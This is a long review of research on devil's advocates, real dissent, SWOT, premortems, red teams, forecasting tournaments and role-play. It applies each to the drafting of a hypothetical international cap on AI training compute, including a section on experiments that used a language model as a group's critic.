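Outside the laboratory, arguments are unscripted, and people who disagree usually know different things. *Productive conflict in group decision making* (Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey, 2002) compared real and assigned dissent among 201 employees and managers in groups of three. In some groups all three members had privately favoured the same option, and in others one member had disagreed with the other two. Some groups of each kind also used a devil's advocate. The study measured how far each group looked for information that supported the option it favoured. Real disagreement did more than the devil's advocate to prevent a one-sided search.

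Confidence was an important mediator of the effect. A group that is sure of its answer has little reason to look for evidence against it. The fall in confidence after a premortem may therefore be useful in a way that a Brier score taken straight afterwards would not capture, since people who are less sure may keep looking. However, with 67 groups across four conditions, the experiment could not detect small effects.

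Another experiment used a "hidden profile", a problem in which the facts favour one option but no group member knows enough of them to see this. For example, three officials might have to choose between two ways of enforcing the compute cap, with every point given equal weight.

| | Official 1 knows | Official 2 knows | Official 3 knows | All three together know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points for inspecting clusters | 3 | 3 | 3 | the same 3 |
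| Points for tracking chip sales | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 different ones |

Each official sees three points for inspections and two for tracking chips, so each arrives in favour of inspections. Because they already agree, they may discuss only the three points they share, although if they pooled what they know, they would have six points for tracking chips and three for inspections.

Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues found that groups whose members all preferred the same inferior option rarely solved such problems. Groups whose members disagreed solved them significantly more often, even when every member's first choice was wrong. They did better still when one member started with the right answer. It made no difference whether one person dissented or everybody favoured something different. Disagreement helped mainly by making the discussion more intense, and to some extent by making it less one-sided.

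This is the best evidence that dissent can improve accuracy, because the problems had correct answers. It also supports Nemeth's claim that a dissenter can help even when wrong. But in a hidden profile, the group's members together have all the facts they need. Much of what would settle the debate over the compute cap, such as how future models will be trained, isn't known to anyone.

An assigned critic may also help when a group already disagrees. *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* (Greitemeyer, Schultz-Hardt and Frey, 2008) examines the tendency to put more money into a failing course of action. Groups of three made a series of decisions about dividing money between two options. Groups showed less of this tendency when their members had started with different preferences and they also used a devil's advocate. The devil's advocate may have kept the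 disagreement going after members would otherwise have settled it. A government that has spent years negotiating a compute cap faces a similar temptation to persist, although persisting is sometimes right.

Evidence from real organisations is much less favourable to dissent. Samba, Van Knippenberg and Miller (2018) pooled 78 articles in *The impact of strategic dissent on organizational outcomes* and concluded that disagreement over strategy among top managers is associated with worse results for their firms. Such disagreement damages relations between managers and disrupts how they exchange and combine information, a process that improved in the laboratory.

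Part of this could be reverse causation, because managers of a struggling firm have more to disagree about. But laboratory groups are usually strangers who will not meet again, while senior managers have budgets and reputations to protect and old quarrels with one another. Government negotiators are more like these managers than like laboratory groups. The benefit of dissent probably depends on whether people are still willing to tell one another what they know.

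### Brainstorming

Brainstorming avoids conflict by asking people to suggest ideas without criticizing them. It is the middle step of the SWOT exercise, so research on brainstorming is about the closest these experiments come to testing SWOT.

Five people listing ideas together usually produce fewer than five people working alone, even after the separate lists are merged and duplicates deleted. In a conversation only one person can speak at a time, and the others may forget their ideas while they wait or decide not to risk sharing them. Coulthart similarly concluded in his dissertation that face-to-face collaboration reduces creativity, and the results of his own experiment were consistent with this.

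These findings are compatible with the 2023 review's favourable verdict if brainstorming is useful because it sets aside time to produce ideas before judging them, which people can do on paper. A group listing threats in a SWOT analysis of the compute cap could write them down silently, as in Klein's premortem. But the experiments mostly count ideas or rate their originality, and a SWOT analysis also requires judging which threats are serious.

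### Language models as the critic

Recent experiments have given the critic's role to a language model, which doesn't face the career and social risks that a human critic does. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* describes an earlier test by Chiang and colleagues in which a model challenged groups making risk predictions. The groups examined the information more carefully, and their decisions improved under some conditions.

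In *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested a harder case, where the dissenter has the least power. They put 96 people into 24 groups, each with three "seniors" and one "junior", and steered the juniors towards a riskier option than the seniors preferred. The groups used text chat to choose a team leader or a contractor. In one version, a language model interrupted after every eight messages with a question that challenged the emerging view. In the other, the junior could also send the model a private objection, which it rephrased and posted as its own.

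The model's own challenges raised the juniors' average satisfaction with the discussion to 4.92 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.79 without the model, but the groups' decisions barely changed. The private channel backfired, lowering the juniors' satisfaction to 2.92 and their sense that it was safe to speak from 4.25 to 3.17. Seniors discounted what the model posted, and one told the researchers, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it."

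Only about a dozen juniors used each version, so the averages are rough. Still, the private channel failed as one would expect from Nemeth's work. The objection was sincere, but the seniors could not see that anyone held it. This also limits how much an assigned role can protect a nervous official, since hiding her conviction may also give the others an excuse to ignore her.

### Choosing between an assigned critic and a real opponent

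AI policy proposals usually have sincere opponents. The drafters of the compute cap could invite a developer who thinks it would cost too much, or a researcher who thinks the limit is too high to protect anyone. On this evidence, they should usually do so before asking a colleague to play an opponent. A real opponent brings information the drafters lack, and they can't dismiss the objections as role-play. Nemeth's experiment with an advocate who believed her script suggests that the drafters shouldn't introduce the guest as the devil's advocate.

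After the Catholic Church abolished the traditional office of devil's advocate in 1983, it invited the writer Christopher Hitchens, who had called Mother Teresa a fraud, to argue against making her a saint. The Church judged his argument irrelevant. Nemeth suspects that his criticism led to closer scrutiny of the evidence, but the result doesn't show whether it did.

*Reflections on adversarial collaboration (2026)* surveyed scholars who had done joint research with people who disagreed with them. The scholars found these projects hard to start and finish, but thought the collaboration improved the research, and many wanted to do it again. Scholars who enjoyed the experience may have been more likely to respond, and they were judging the quality of their own work. A group with a week to comment on a draft treaty may not have time for such a project, but it could still invite an opponent to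 a single meeting.

An assigned critic is the better choice when the real opponent won't take part. A government that plans to cheat on the cap won't explain how, so a red team has to play its part. Nemeth is sceptical of red teams because role-players lack the conviction that makes people reconsider. That objection is weaker when the drafters can check the criticism. Suppose the cap requires reports only from clusters of more than 10,000 chips. A red team could point out that a developer might spread 40,000 chips over five sites of 8,000 each and report nothing. The drafters can ask engineers whether a training run would work across those sites, and the answer doesn't depend on the red team's conviction.

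Another reason to use insiders is secrecy, since a government may not want to show its negotiating position to the people it will negotiate with. Insiders are also useful when the real opponents all object for the same reason. If everyone who objects to the cap does so because of its cost, somebody has to be asked to argue that it is too weak. The organisers might look for a person who likes taking the other side. McIntyre, Hales and Moon (2026), in *Who Plays Devil's Advocate?*, developed a 26-question measure of that tendency in four studies with 1,481 people, though people who like the role are not necessarily good at it.

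Devil's advocates and red teams can both fail because nobody has to respond to them. In War on the Rocks, a former member of a US Central Command red team recalls planners who accepted criticism but had no process for acting on it. Assigning owners, as in UFMCS's premortem, would provide part of that process. For the compute cap, each objection could go to whoever drafted the relevant clause, who would have to change it or justify it in writing.

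## What records of use in organisations show

The experiments controlled who used a technique, but most lasted a few hours, and hardly any participants faced the consequences of their plans. Firms and government agencies have used the techniques on real plans, sometimes for years. Their records are good evidence of how people use a technique at work, but weaker evidence of its effects, because people who choose to use a technique may differ in other ways from people who do not.

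### SWOT in companies

Managers use SWOT more than any other strategy tool, and almost everything known about its effects comes from observing or asking them. In the early 1990s, Britain's Department of Trade and Industry ran a scheme in which consultants worked with manufacturers on their plans. Hill and Westbrook (1997), in *SWOT Analysis*, reviewed 50 companies in the scheme. More than 20 had done a SWOT, with 14 consulting firms involved. The lists averaged over 40 entries, many of them too general to mean anything. Nobody ranked the entries, checked whether they were true, or used the lists in the later stages of planning.

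The same faults turned up in every company that used SWOT, which is strong evidence of wasted effort. Counts of this kind can't show whether the companies that skipped SWOT planned any better, so they aren't evidence that SWOT did harm.

King, Freyn and Morrison (2023), in *SWOT analysis problems and solutions*, asked about the same complaints in a survey of 41 people who had carried out a SWOT at work, recruited through professional groups on LinkedIn. Most reported three to six entries in each box, so a typical list would be about half as long as the British ones. They also said they often consulted data, but they still tended to find their lists too long and had trouble with vague wording and entries that fitted two boxes. Practice may have improved since the 1990s, or respondents may have described their own work more favourably than an observer would.

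Another survey, of managers at Fortune 1000 companies, is weak evidence that SWOT harms performance, though critics often cite it as proof. *Antecedents and consequences of marketing strategy making* (Menon and colleagues, 1999) covers more than 200 marketing decisions and relates seven components of strategy making to creativity, learning and market performance. One component is situation analysis, the general task of assessing a firm and its market, and SWOT is only one way to do that. The abstract reports that the components had different effects, and it mentions neither SWOT nor harm. Even a clear link between SWOT and poor results would be hard to interpret, because a firm in trouble has more reason to assess its situation.

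Helms and Nixon (2010), in *Exploring SWOT analysis*, reviewed a decade of academic articles. They considered the tool useful for planning but concluded that research still lacked quantifiable findings on its success. By then, people were applying it to countries and industries as well as firms.

Koch, who taught marketing at Swinburne University in Australia, replied that Hill and Westbrook had judged SWOT by cases of misuse, and that a fair test would also include companies that used it well. His own evidence doesn't provide such a test. Much of it comes from SWOTs that his postgraduate students, mostly middle managers, wrote about their employers, and he lists much the same faults: vague entries, overly broad entries, and entries in the wrong box. His objection is also weaker because the British study didn't pick out the worst cases. All 14 consulting firms misused the tool, so an organisation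 that adopts it should expect to misuse it too.

A better defence of SWOT is that the discussion matters more than the list. Pickton and Wright (1998), in *What's swot in strategic analysis?*, interviewed 90 senior managers and worked with ten companies on their plans, using SWOT as an opening exercise. In one company, senior and middle managers did the exercise separately and gave very different accounts of the firm's strengths and weaknesses, which led the company to find out why. Managers reported better teamwork and a better shared understanding of the business. If SWOT works this way, it could be useful even when nobody uses the list afterwards, because the discussion may already have changed people's minds.

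However, Pickton and Wright were reporting impressions from a project they ran themselves, and they had no comparison companies that held the same meetings without the four boxes. The disagreement between the managers came to light because two groups worked separately, which they could have done without the boxes.

Another of their cases suggests that the useful work comes after the SWOT boxes are filled in. Staff at an engineering firm listed 33 entries, and a possible new competitor looked like the main threat. A consultant and a group of managers then scored each threat for likelihood and impact, and a local shortage of skilled staff came out as much more pressing. Nobody reported which threat ended up harming the firm. If the scores were right, the improvement came from the scoring, which ordinary SWOT leaves out. The consultants in the British scheme had dropped a different part of the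 method. In the original SOFT procedure, as Puyt and colleagues reconstruct it, each manager wrote down eight to ten issues and had to give evidence for how he classified them.

Pickton and Wright also noticed that managers could not decide where to put exchange rates, which may move in a firm's favour or against it. A change of government in a leading state is similarly hard to place in a SWOT analysis of the compute cap, because it could bring in a supporter or an opponent. Classifying it as an opportunity or a threat requires a forecast, and SWOT has no step for making one.

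No controlled experiment appears to have compared decisions made with and without SWOT. Product on Purpose's *SWOT* (2026), an entry in a library that grades reasoning tools by their evidence, also found none. The closest study is *Training hospital managers for strategic planning and management* (Terzic-Supic, Bjegovic-Mikanovic and colleagues, 2015), in which management teams from 20 hospitals in Serbia wrote a SWOT at the start of a course and another a year later. Three reviewers graded both without knowing which hospital had written them. Average grades rose on every measure, by 0.35 to 0.49 points on a five-point scale.

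The study had no untrained hospitals for comparison, and the grades covered such things as whether a team had arranged its entries by importance. It therefore suggests that people can learn to write a better SWOT, but it doesn't show that a better SWOT leads to better decisions. The teams were also supposed to derive strategies by pairing the boxes, but for weaknesses and threats they "could not or did not want to imagine this scenario", whereas a premortem starts by making people imagine it.

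Researchers could test SWOT properly at low cost. They could give teams disguised accounts of real business decisions, ask half the teams to fill in a SWOT grid and the other half to discuss the decision for the same length of time, and compare their choices. Without such a test, drafters of the compute cap can expect little from SWOT beyond a reminder to consider both advantages and drawbacks.

### Finished intelligence reports

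US intelligence agencies used structured techniques much more after their mistaken reports on Iraqi weapons. But Heuer observed in 2009 that no part of the intelligence community had the authority or the resources to test the techniques systematically. In 2014, RAND researchers interviewed managers, analysts and methodology specialists, and found that none of the interviewees' agencies routinely measured how often analysts used the techniques or what difference they made.

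In *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, Artner, Girven and Bruce (2017) also tried out one way of filling the gap. They read 63 finished documents and looked for signs of a structured technique in each. Some of the documents came from the National Intelligence Council (NIC), which draws on analysts from all the U.S. intelligence agencies.

| Documents | Number read | Openly used a technique | Techniques |
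|---|---|---|---|
| CIA assessments, two weeks in July 2014 | 29 | 6 | Scenarios (3), check of key assumptions, Team A/Team B, warning indicators |
| NIC products, July 2014 | 14 | 4 | Scenarios (2), "what if" exercise, warning indicators |
| CIA and DIA documents on four issues, 2013 | 20 | 8 | Scenarios (5), brainstorming, warning indicators, historical analogies |

Analysts may have used techniques they did not mention, but Artner and colleagues thought this unlikely for most of the CIA papers because nearly all included a note on research methods.

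Documents that didn't use a structured technique tended to give a single outlook, that the present situation or trend would continue. Documents that used one covered a broader range of outcomes and implications. They were also somewhat better at separating assumptions from judgments and at explaining their logic. The two groups did about equally well on the other standards in ICD 203, and some of the documents without techniques were outstanding.

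Part of this difference follows by definition. Of the 18 documents that used a technique, ten used scenarios, which describe several ways events could go. A paper that describes three futures covers more outcomes than a paper that describes one. It is harder to judge whether the additional futures were plausible and useful. Covering more outcomes may even reduce accuracy. Artner and colleagues cite two experiments by Philip Tetlock in which developing scenarios made people's predictions worse. Defenders reply that the agencies use scenarios to prepare officials for several futures, not to predict one.

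The documents also contain little about the techniques most relevant to the compute cap. None of the 18 openly used SWOT, ACH or a premortem. The closest to a premortem was the "what if" exercise, which assumed that a harmful event had happened and examined how it could have come about. Like a premortem, it did not address how likely the event was. In the Team A/Team B paper, two groups developed rival views of a country's political future. RAND's reviewers could not tell whether the groups really disagreed or were playing roles, a difference that mattered a great deal in Nemeth's experiments.

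The review did not examine accuracy, which would have been difficult. To score a report, a reviewer has to know what eventually happened and adjust for how hard the question was, so that analysts who make easy calls do not look best. A scenario paper that describes three futures without probabilities cannot be scored this way because it contains no forecast. Its analysts can claim to have foreseen whichever of the three happens, or say they were not predicting if none does.

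Every document that used a technique dealt with what analysts call a mystery, a future that nobody can yet know, such as whether a state will join the cap. None dealt with a puzzle, a question of fact that enough evidence would settle, such as whether a state already has a hidden cluster. Answers to puzzles are easier to score later, so reviewing reports on past puzzles would be a better way to look for gains in accuracy.

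The analysts who wrote these documents also chose whether to use a technique. Many analysts told RAND that the techniques take too long for work on a short deadline. Documents with techniques may therefore have come from analysts with more time, which could explain some of these documents' advantage.

The review is more useful for testing the practitioners' defence that a structured report lets other people check the reasoning. The paper built on an assumptions check supports this defence, because its appendix listed four key assumptions, the analysts' confidence in each, and how much depended on it. But most of the scenario papers in the 2013 sample did not explain how their scenarios were developed, and most gave no concrete signs for telling which one was coming true. Artner and colleagues also doubted that senior officials would have time to retrace an argument that leads to several opposing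 outcomes. A minister voting on the compute cap may find one forecast with its main assumption stated more useful than four well-argued scenarios.

RAND suggested a study of many more reports, comparing the quality scores that ODNI's reviewers already give to reports that used the techniques and reports that didn't. But those scores depend partly on whether a report considers alternatives, so reports built on scenarios would have an advantage. RAND also proposed controlled experiments on groups working under realistic conditions, which would avoid this problem.

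### Premortems at a nuclear site

The largest count of what premortems produce comes from the Savannah River Site, a US Department of Energy nuclear site in South Carolina. EFCOG, a group of the department's contractors, describes the site's premortems in *Use of Premortem Technique in Risk Identification*, a 2017 paper that recommends the technique. The site tried its first premortem soon after Klein's article appeared in 2007 and then made the exercise routine. The sessions followed Klein's procedure closely, sometimes with a "wild card" participant from outside the project.

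Over almost eight years, the site held 39 premortems and recorded 1,232 risks. The average session took about three hours and produced 32 risks, with a range of 11 to 60. In a later review, each project team went through the parts of the work, such as design or testing, and looked for further risks. Of the 425 risks that ended up in project registers, 313 (74 per cent) came from the premortem and 112 from the later review. About a fifth of the risks from each source were either rated high or were outside events beyond the project's control, so the premortems did not produce only trivial risks.

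The premortem went first, so its 74 per cent share at Savannah River is what one would expect even if it were no better than the later review. Suppose a project faces 100 risks, and two equally good methods each have a 65 per cent chance of finding any one of them, independently. The first method used finds 65 risks, and the second adds 65 per cent of the remaining 35, which is about 23. The first method therefore accounts for 74 per cent of the 88 risks in the register. Its share is even higher if both methods tend to overlook the same risks. EFCOG adds that other methods identify only a fraction as many risks in the same time, but gives no figures.

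Many of the premortem risks seem not to have reached the risk registers. Premortems on projects produced 34 risks on average, so the 19 projects that had reached the grading stage would have started with about 650. If the 425 risks in the registers come from those projects, at most about two-thirds of the premortem risks were kept. Teams may have merged duplicates or dropped risks they thought negligible.

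An accurate count of risks would not show that fewer projects failed. Recording a risk in a register helps only if the risk was real, the team would otherwise have missed it, and the remedy worked. EFCOG reports nothing on these points, or on whether the projects kept to their budgets and schedules. Projects with longer lists might even fail more often, since difficult projects have more risks to record.

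The site could learn much more from finished projects. For each one, somebody could list the serious problems that occurred and count how many had appeared in the premortem and how many in the later review. Anticipating seven out of ten problems in a premortem would be impressive however long its list was. The drafters of a compute cap would have to wait years for such a check, but they could prepare for it by keeping their premortem list.

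The record shows that project teams can do a premortem in half a day and will use the results, whereas nobody looked at the SWOT lists again. But this may be due as much to the organisation as to the technique. The Department of Energy requires risk management, so each project needed a risk register, and the premortem supplied the first entries.

### Team B

The most famous red team in intelligence influenced policy debate but was wrong on important points. In the mid-1970s, critics argued that the CIA had underestimated the growth of Soviet missile forces in the 1960s and took too mild a view of Soviet aims. In 1976 George H. W. Bush, then Director of Central Intelligence, approved an experiment in which panels of outside experts, together called Team B, wrote a rival assessment using the same secret information as the government's analysts, Team A. The panel on Soviet objectives, led by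 the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, concluded that Moscow was seeking military superiority and the ability to fight and win a nuclear war.

As a red team should, the panel identified and attacked an assumption in the official estimates, that Soviet leaders thought about nuclear war much as Americans did. But its own judgments erred in the other direction. It expected the Soviet Union to have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, and the true number was less than half that. It also suggested that the Soviets might have deployed a new way of detecting submarines without sound, though it found no evidence that they had.

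A 1989 CIA review found that the official estimates had also overstated the pace of Soviet modernisation from the mid-1970s onwards, so on that question the critics were pushing the analysts towards a larger error.

The choice of members probably explains much of this. The organisers picked people who already took a harsher view of the Soviet Union than the CIA did, and a Senate committee criticised the panel in 1978 for representing only one part of the range of opinion. Nobody set up a panel to argue that the official estimates were too high. Nemeth's experiments support using critics who believe what they say, as Pipes and his colleagues certainly did. Their sincerity may have made others think harder, but it did not make their estimates more accurate.

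Defenders of Team B answer that it was right about Soviet military doctrine, which did take the idea of winning a nuclear war seriously. A single case can't show how often red teams overestimate threats, but a red team assessing the compute cap could easily make the same mistake. If all its members feared secret training, they would tend to take unexplained power stations as evidence of hidden clusters. The drafters could add someone who thinks the danger is exaggerated, and ask both sides for probabilities that can later be checked against events.

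### Quiet premortems in defence planning

Team B's conclusions reached the newspapers before the end of 1976 and were used in the debate over arms control. Fear of leaks also shapes how officials use premortems. *Conducting a Pre-Mortem* (Miller and Rosenblum, 2017) describes using the exercise on American defence strategies and plans. From 2002 to 2007, Miller led an outside red team that reviewed military concepts and strategies for the Pentagon. Miller and Rosenblum write that in about two dozen reviews, the red team and the officials who had requested the review always learned something new from the premortem.

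This is encouraging but very weak evidence. The organisers judged their own exercise, and almost any hour of discussion among informed people would produce "something new". The organisers do not say how many plans changed or whether the changed plans worked better.

Miller and Rosenblum's account of what can go wrong is more informative, because enthusiasts for a technique have little reason to invent its drawbacks. Internal opponents can use the list of failures against the plan, telling the secretary of defence that a group found a dozen major problems within an hour. The list, or just the news that a premortem took place, can leak to the press or Congress and undermine support for the plan. Participants can also water the plan down, deliberately or not, or delay it by trying in vain to remove every risk. Miller and Rosenblum point out that a plan with very little risk may also have little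 to gain.

All three dangers apply to the compute cap. A premortem on the cap would produce a list of ways to evade the inspectors, which would help a government that planned to cheat. A state that opposed the agreement could quote the list as proof that the agreement was unworkable. The drafters could respond to each imagined failure by adding another exemption, until the cap no longer limited anyone.

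Miller and Rosenblum deal with these risks by holding premortems quietly, in a trusted group, and keeping no written record. This protects the plan, but a small trusted group is less likely to include the opponents whose objections would be most useful. Without a record, nobody can assign each cause of failure to an owner and review it later, as UFMCS recommends, and researchers have nothing to study. A sealed list of the imagined failures, opened once the plan had run for several years, would keep most of the protection and let officials compare those failures with the ones that happened.

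## Trials scored against known outcomes or rated reports

A list of imagined failures can show whether a technique worked only if someone later compares the list with events, which organisations seldom do. Forecasting tournaments always make this comparison, because every question has a closing date and every answer gets a score. The best evidence comes from a tournament that began in 2011, funded by the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the research arm of the US intelligence agencies. Five university teams competed to give the most accurate probabilities for political and economic events, such as Silvio Berlusconi leaving office before January 2012. The Good Judgment Project, which won the first two years, also ran experiments in which it randomly assigned its volunteers to different kinds of training and teamwork.

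### Short training and teams

*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports on those two years, which covered 199 questions. In the first year, almost 1,600 volunteers received either no training, about 45 minutes of probability training, or a scenario course of the same length. In each group, some worked alone, some worked alone but could see the spread of others' forecasts, and some worked in online teams of up to 25.

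Probability training taught people to start from a reference class (a set of comparable past cases) and to average estimates from models, polls and expert panels. It also taught them to watch for overconfidence and neglect of base rates. Scenario training taught them to imagine more possible futures, question their assumptions and use decision trees. Scenario training closely resembled courses that intelligence agencies already gave, so it is the closest the tournament came to testing structured analytic techniques.

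The scores below are for first-year questions that stayed open for at least a month. The tournament used the original form of the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between forecast and result for every possible outcome. On a yes-or-no question, always answering 0.5 therefore scores 0.5, instead of the 0.25 it would score if only one outcome were counted.

| First-year forecasters | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
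|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Alone, scenario training | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| Alone, probability training | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| Team, no training | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Team, scenario training | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| Team, probability training | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.19 |

Both courses made people more accurate, and probability training helped more than scenario training across all the working arrangements. But among people who worked alone and answered more than 30 questions, the two did about equally well, improving scores by 10 and 11 per cent. Probability training continued to improve scores by 6 to 12 per cent in the three later years of the tournament. The designers of the training kept revising it but always kept it to an hour or less.

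These gains are reliable but small. For people working alone, probability training cut the first-week score from 0.44 to 0.40. On the usual scale for yes-or-no questions, that is 0.22 to 0.20, or about the difference between a forecast that misses by 0.47 and one that misses by 0.45. A minister would not notice this on any one question, but an agency that makes thousands of forecasts a year would gain a good deal from 45 minutes of training per analyst.

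Teamwork helped more, especially as a question neared its closing date. Teams also beat people who could see the crowd's forecasts but not discuss them, which suggests that exchanging news and reasons helped beyond seeing other people's forecasts. Members who commented more tended to be more accurate, though this may be because keen forecasters comment more.

Training and teamwork partly substituted for each other. In the second year, teams with probability training scored 0.40 in the first week and untrained teams scored 0.38, and both scored 0.16 in the last week. Some people on the untrained teams had taken the scenario course a year earlier, which would have narrowed the gap. Still, a group that already argues well and shares what it finds may gain little from a short course.

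Choosing the right people made the largest difference. The project put its 60 best first-year forecasters into five teams, and in the second year these "superforecasters" scored 0.25 in the first week and 0.07 in the last. Their scores did not slip back towards the average, as they should have if the forecasters had just been lucky. They also updated more often, making 7.8 forecasts per question compared with 1.6 in ordinary teams, so the result reflects effort and strong teammates as well as talent. For a group judging the compute cap, one or two members with a scored record of past forecasts may help more than any of the four techniques.

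The tournament also provides weak evidence about which part of the training mattered. In its fourth year, trained forecasters ticked boxes to show which of ten principles they had used for each forecast. Forecasts that drew on comparison classes were more accurate than the rest. A module on political reasoning, which taught people to identify the key players, look for other perspectives and allow for wild cards, showed no such benefit. Because forecasters chose which boxes to tick, this is only a correlation, but it suggests that base rates, which are not part of ACH, helped more than the kind of advice found in red-team manuals.

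No method does well on every question. One question asked whether a confrontation involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill at least one civilian by the end of 2011. The best forecasters started at about 20 per cent, the base rate for a period of that length, and lowered their estimates as quiet weeks passed. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death, and the organisers scored this as a yes. Trained teams scored 1.44 on the question, worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone. Those scores correspond to probabilities of roughly 15 and 19 per cent. The trained teams did worse because they followed a sensible rule. A compute cap would also be a single case, and its outcome would be weak evidence of whether the people who judged it had reasoned well.

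The questions stayed open for 102 days on average, while the cap's drafters need to look ten years ahead or more. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, scored forecasts that experts had made in 1988 and 1997 over periods of 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons but not at predicting changes to national borders. The specialists' advantage was also sensitive to single events. It would have grown if Iran had built a bomb before 2022 and disappeared if a nuclear war had broken out. Some forecasting skill therefore lasts over decades on matters that change slowly, which may include whether states stay in a treaty. The study did not test whether 45 minutes of training would improve forecasts that far ahead.

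### How scenarios inflate probabilities

The good result for scenario training seems to conflict with Philip Tetlock's earlier finding, cited by RAND's reviewers, that developing scenarios made experts' predictions worse. Tetlock had collected forecasts from political and economic experts for almost twenty years. In the scenario exercise, he asked some of them about the Japanese economy and, around the time of a Quebec independence referendum, about the possible break-up of Canada. *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, Collins's review of Tetlock's book, explains that the experts first answered the simple question and then gave probabilities for many branches of it, which combined election results, referendum results, economic downturns and levels of ill feeling.

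The experts' answers to the simple question about Canada added up to 1, as they should, but their probabilities for the branches added up to 1.58 on average. The people Tetlock called foxes, who draw on many small ideas, normally forecast better than "hedgehogs", who apply one big theory to everything. But the foxes were the worst affected, and their branches added up to 2.09. Forcing the numbers to add up to 1 did not undo the harm, because the foxes ended with different forecasts from the ones they started with, and their accuracy fell to the hedgehogs' level. According to Econlib (2006), the foxes who specialised in the subject suffered most, and the exercise raised people's probabilities for events that never happened.

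Tetlock's explanation is that people easily believe a vivid, specific story and lose sight of the other possibilities while following it. Mandel's four-tribe experiment found the same inflation when analysts judged named possibilities one at a time. A made-up example shows how this inflation can distort a forecast even after someone corrects the total. A planner gives the compute cap a 0.3 probability of collapsing within ten years and a 0.7 probability of surviving. She then lists four ways it could collapse: a new government bars the inspectors, a leading state withdraws, developers learn to do without large clusters, or a flagrant breach goes unpunished. Each seems plausible enough that she gives it 0.15, for a total of 0.6.

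| | Before the exercise | After writing four stories of collapse | After dividing by the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap collapses | 0.30 | 4 × 0.15 = 0.60 | 0.46 |
| Cap survives | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| Total | 1.00 | 1.30 | 1.00 |

The planner has learned nothing about the cap, yet she now thinks collapse is one and a half times as likely as she did an hour earlier. If agreements of this kind collapse 30 per cent of the time, the change worsens her average Brier score (on the usual scale) from 0.21 to 0.24. Had she also written four equally persuasive stories of survival and doubled the probability of survival, dividing by the total of 2.0 would have brought her back to 0.3. Her forecast got worse because she described one outcome in more detail than the other, as a premortem requires. Collins similarly thinks advocates of premortems and red teams should consider the possible harm to some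 forecasters.

The inflation would help someone whose initial estimate was too low. It can also affect judgments about the past. In *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws*, Tetlock and Lebow (2001) had experts imagine how history might have gone differently. The more effort the experts put into alternative pasts, the more they risked giving too much probability to too many of them.

The tournament's scenario course may have avoided the problem because its designers knew about it. The course taught people to make their probabilities sum to 1 and warned them against overpredicting change. Its students also learned a general habit and then judged whole questions, whereas Tetlock's experts had to assign a probability to every branch. No trial has compared scenario work with and without the warnings, so this explanation is a guess.

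### Role-play and analogies in novel conflicts

Tournament questions mostly concern events that forecasters watch from outside. But whether a compute cap succeeds depends on how particular governments and firms respond to the agreement and to one another. Forecasting researchers Kesten Green and J. Scott Armstrong tested methods for predicting decisions of this kind. They gave people descriptions of real conflicts with the parties' identities disguised, including a nurses' pay dispute and a quarrel between countries over water, and asked them to choose the parties' final decision from a list.

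*Structured Analogies for Forecasting* (2007) reported that experts using their unaided judgment on eight conflicts were right 32 per cent of the time, compared with 28 per cent for guessing. Other experts each listed similar past conflicts, rated how similar each one was, and said which of the possible decisions it pointed to. An administrator then worked out the forecast from these answers, so that the experts could not adjust it themselves.

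Green and Armstrong also tried role-play, in which each participant took the part of someone in the conflict and the group acted out the dispute until it reached a decision. That decision served as the forecast. In *Role Thinking* (2011) they compared this with asking people only to think about the conflict from each party's point of view.

| Method | Forecasts that were right |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 28% |
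| Experts' unaided judgment | 32% |
| Thinking from each party's point of view | about a third |
| Structured analogies | 46% |
| Structured analogies, from experts who had two or more analogies and direct experience of the closest | 60% |
| Role-play by groups of students | 60% |

A red team that imagines what a cheating ministry would do, without playing out the conflict with other parties, is using something close to the method that barely beat guessing. Green and Armstrong's explanation is that a conflict is too complicated for one person to think through, because each side's choice depends on the other's, whereas people who interact work through those choices as they go. On this evidence, the organisers of an exercise on the compute cap should also have people play inspectors, a rival state and a developer, and let them bargain.

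The figures deserve caution. The hundreds of forecasts cover the same eight or nine conflicts, so they are not independent tests, and the methods might have ranked differently on other conflicts. The researchers wrote the role descriptions knowing how each dispute had ended, so the wording may have steered players towards the actual outcome. Participants chose from a short list of decisions, but a compute cap may fail because of a response that nobody has listed. The researchers also advocate the methods they were testing.

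*Relative Performance of Methods for Forecasting Special Events* (Nikolopoulos et al., 2015) found a much smaller benefit from structured analogies, which improved accuracy by about 8 per cent over unaided judgment. Group discussion improved it by more than 50 per cent.

The best result for analogies came from experts who had lived through a similar case. The compute cap can't meet that condition, because nobody has direct experience of an agreement that limits computation. Role-play depends less on precedent, since the players need only understand their own side's interests, but students can play nurses or managers more convincingly than a government deciding whether to hide a training run. A single role-play yields a single decision, so a group that wants a probability has to repeat the exercise with different players. If a state cheats in three of ten runs, the group can use 0.3 as a starting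 estimate.

### Better-rated reports on a group platform

Much of an analyst's work produces no forecast that can be scored. IARPA's CREATE programme (Crowdsourcing Evidence, Argumentation, Thinking and Evaluation) therefore focused on the quality of reasoning rather than accuracy. Its teams built online platforms that helped analysts in different places use structured techniques to weigh evidence and challenge assumptions together. Users of one platform, TRACE, wrote better-reasoned answers than people following a fixed sequence of steps. GCN (2017) reported that TRACE's developers meant it to draw on debate, analogies and crowdsourcing.

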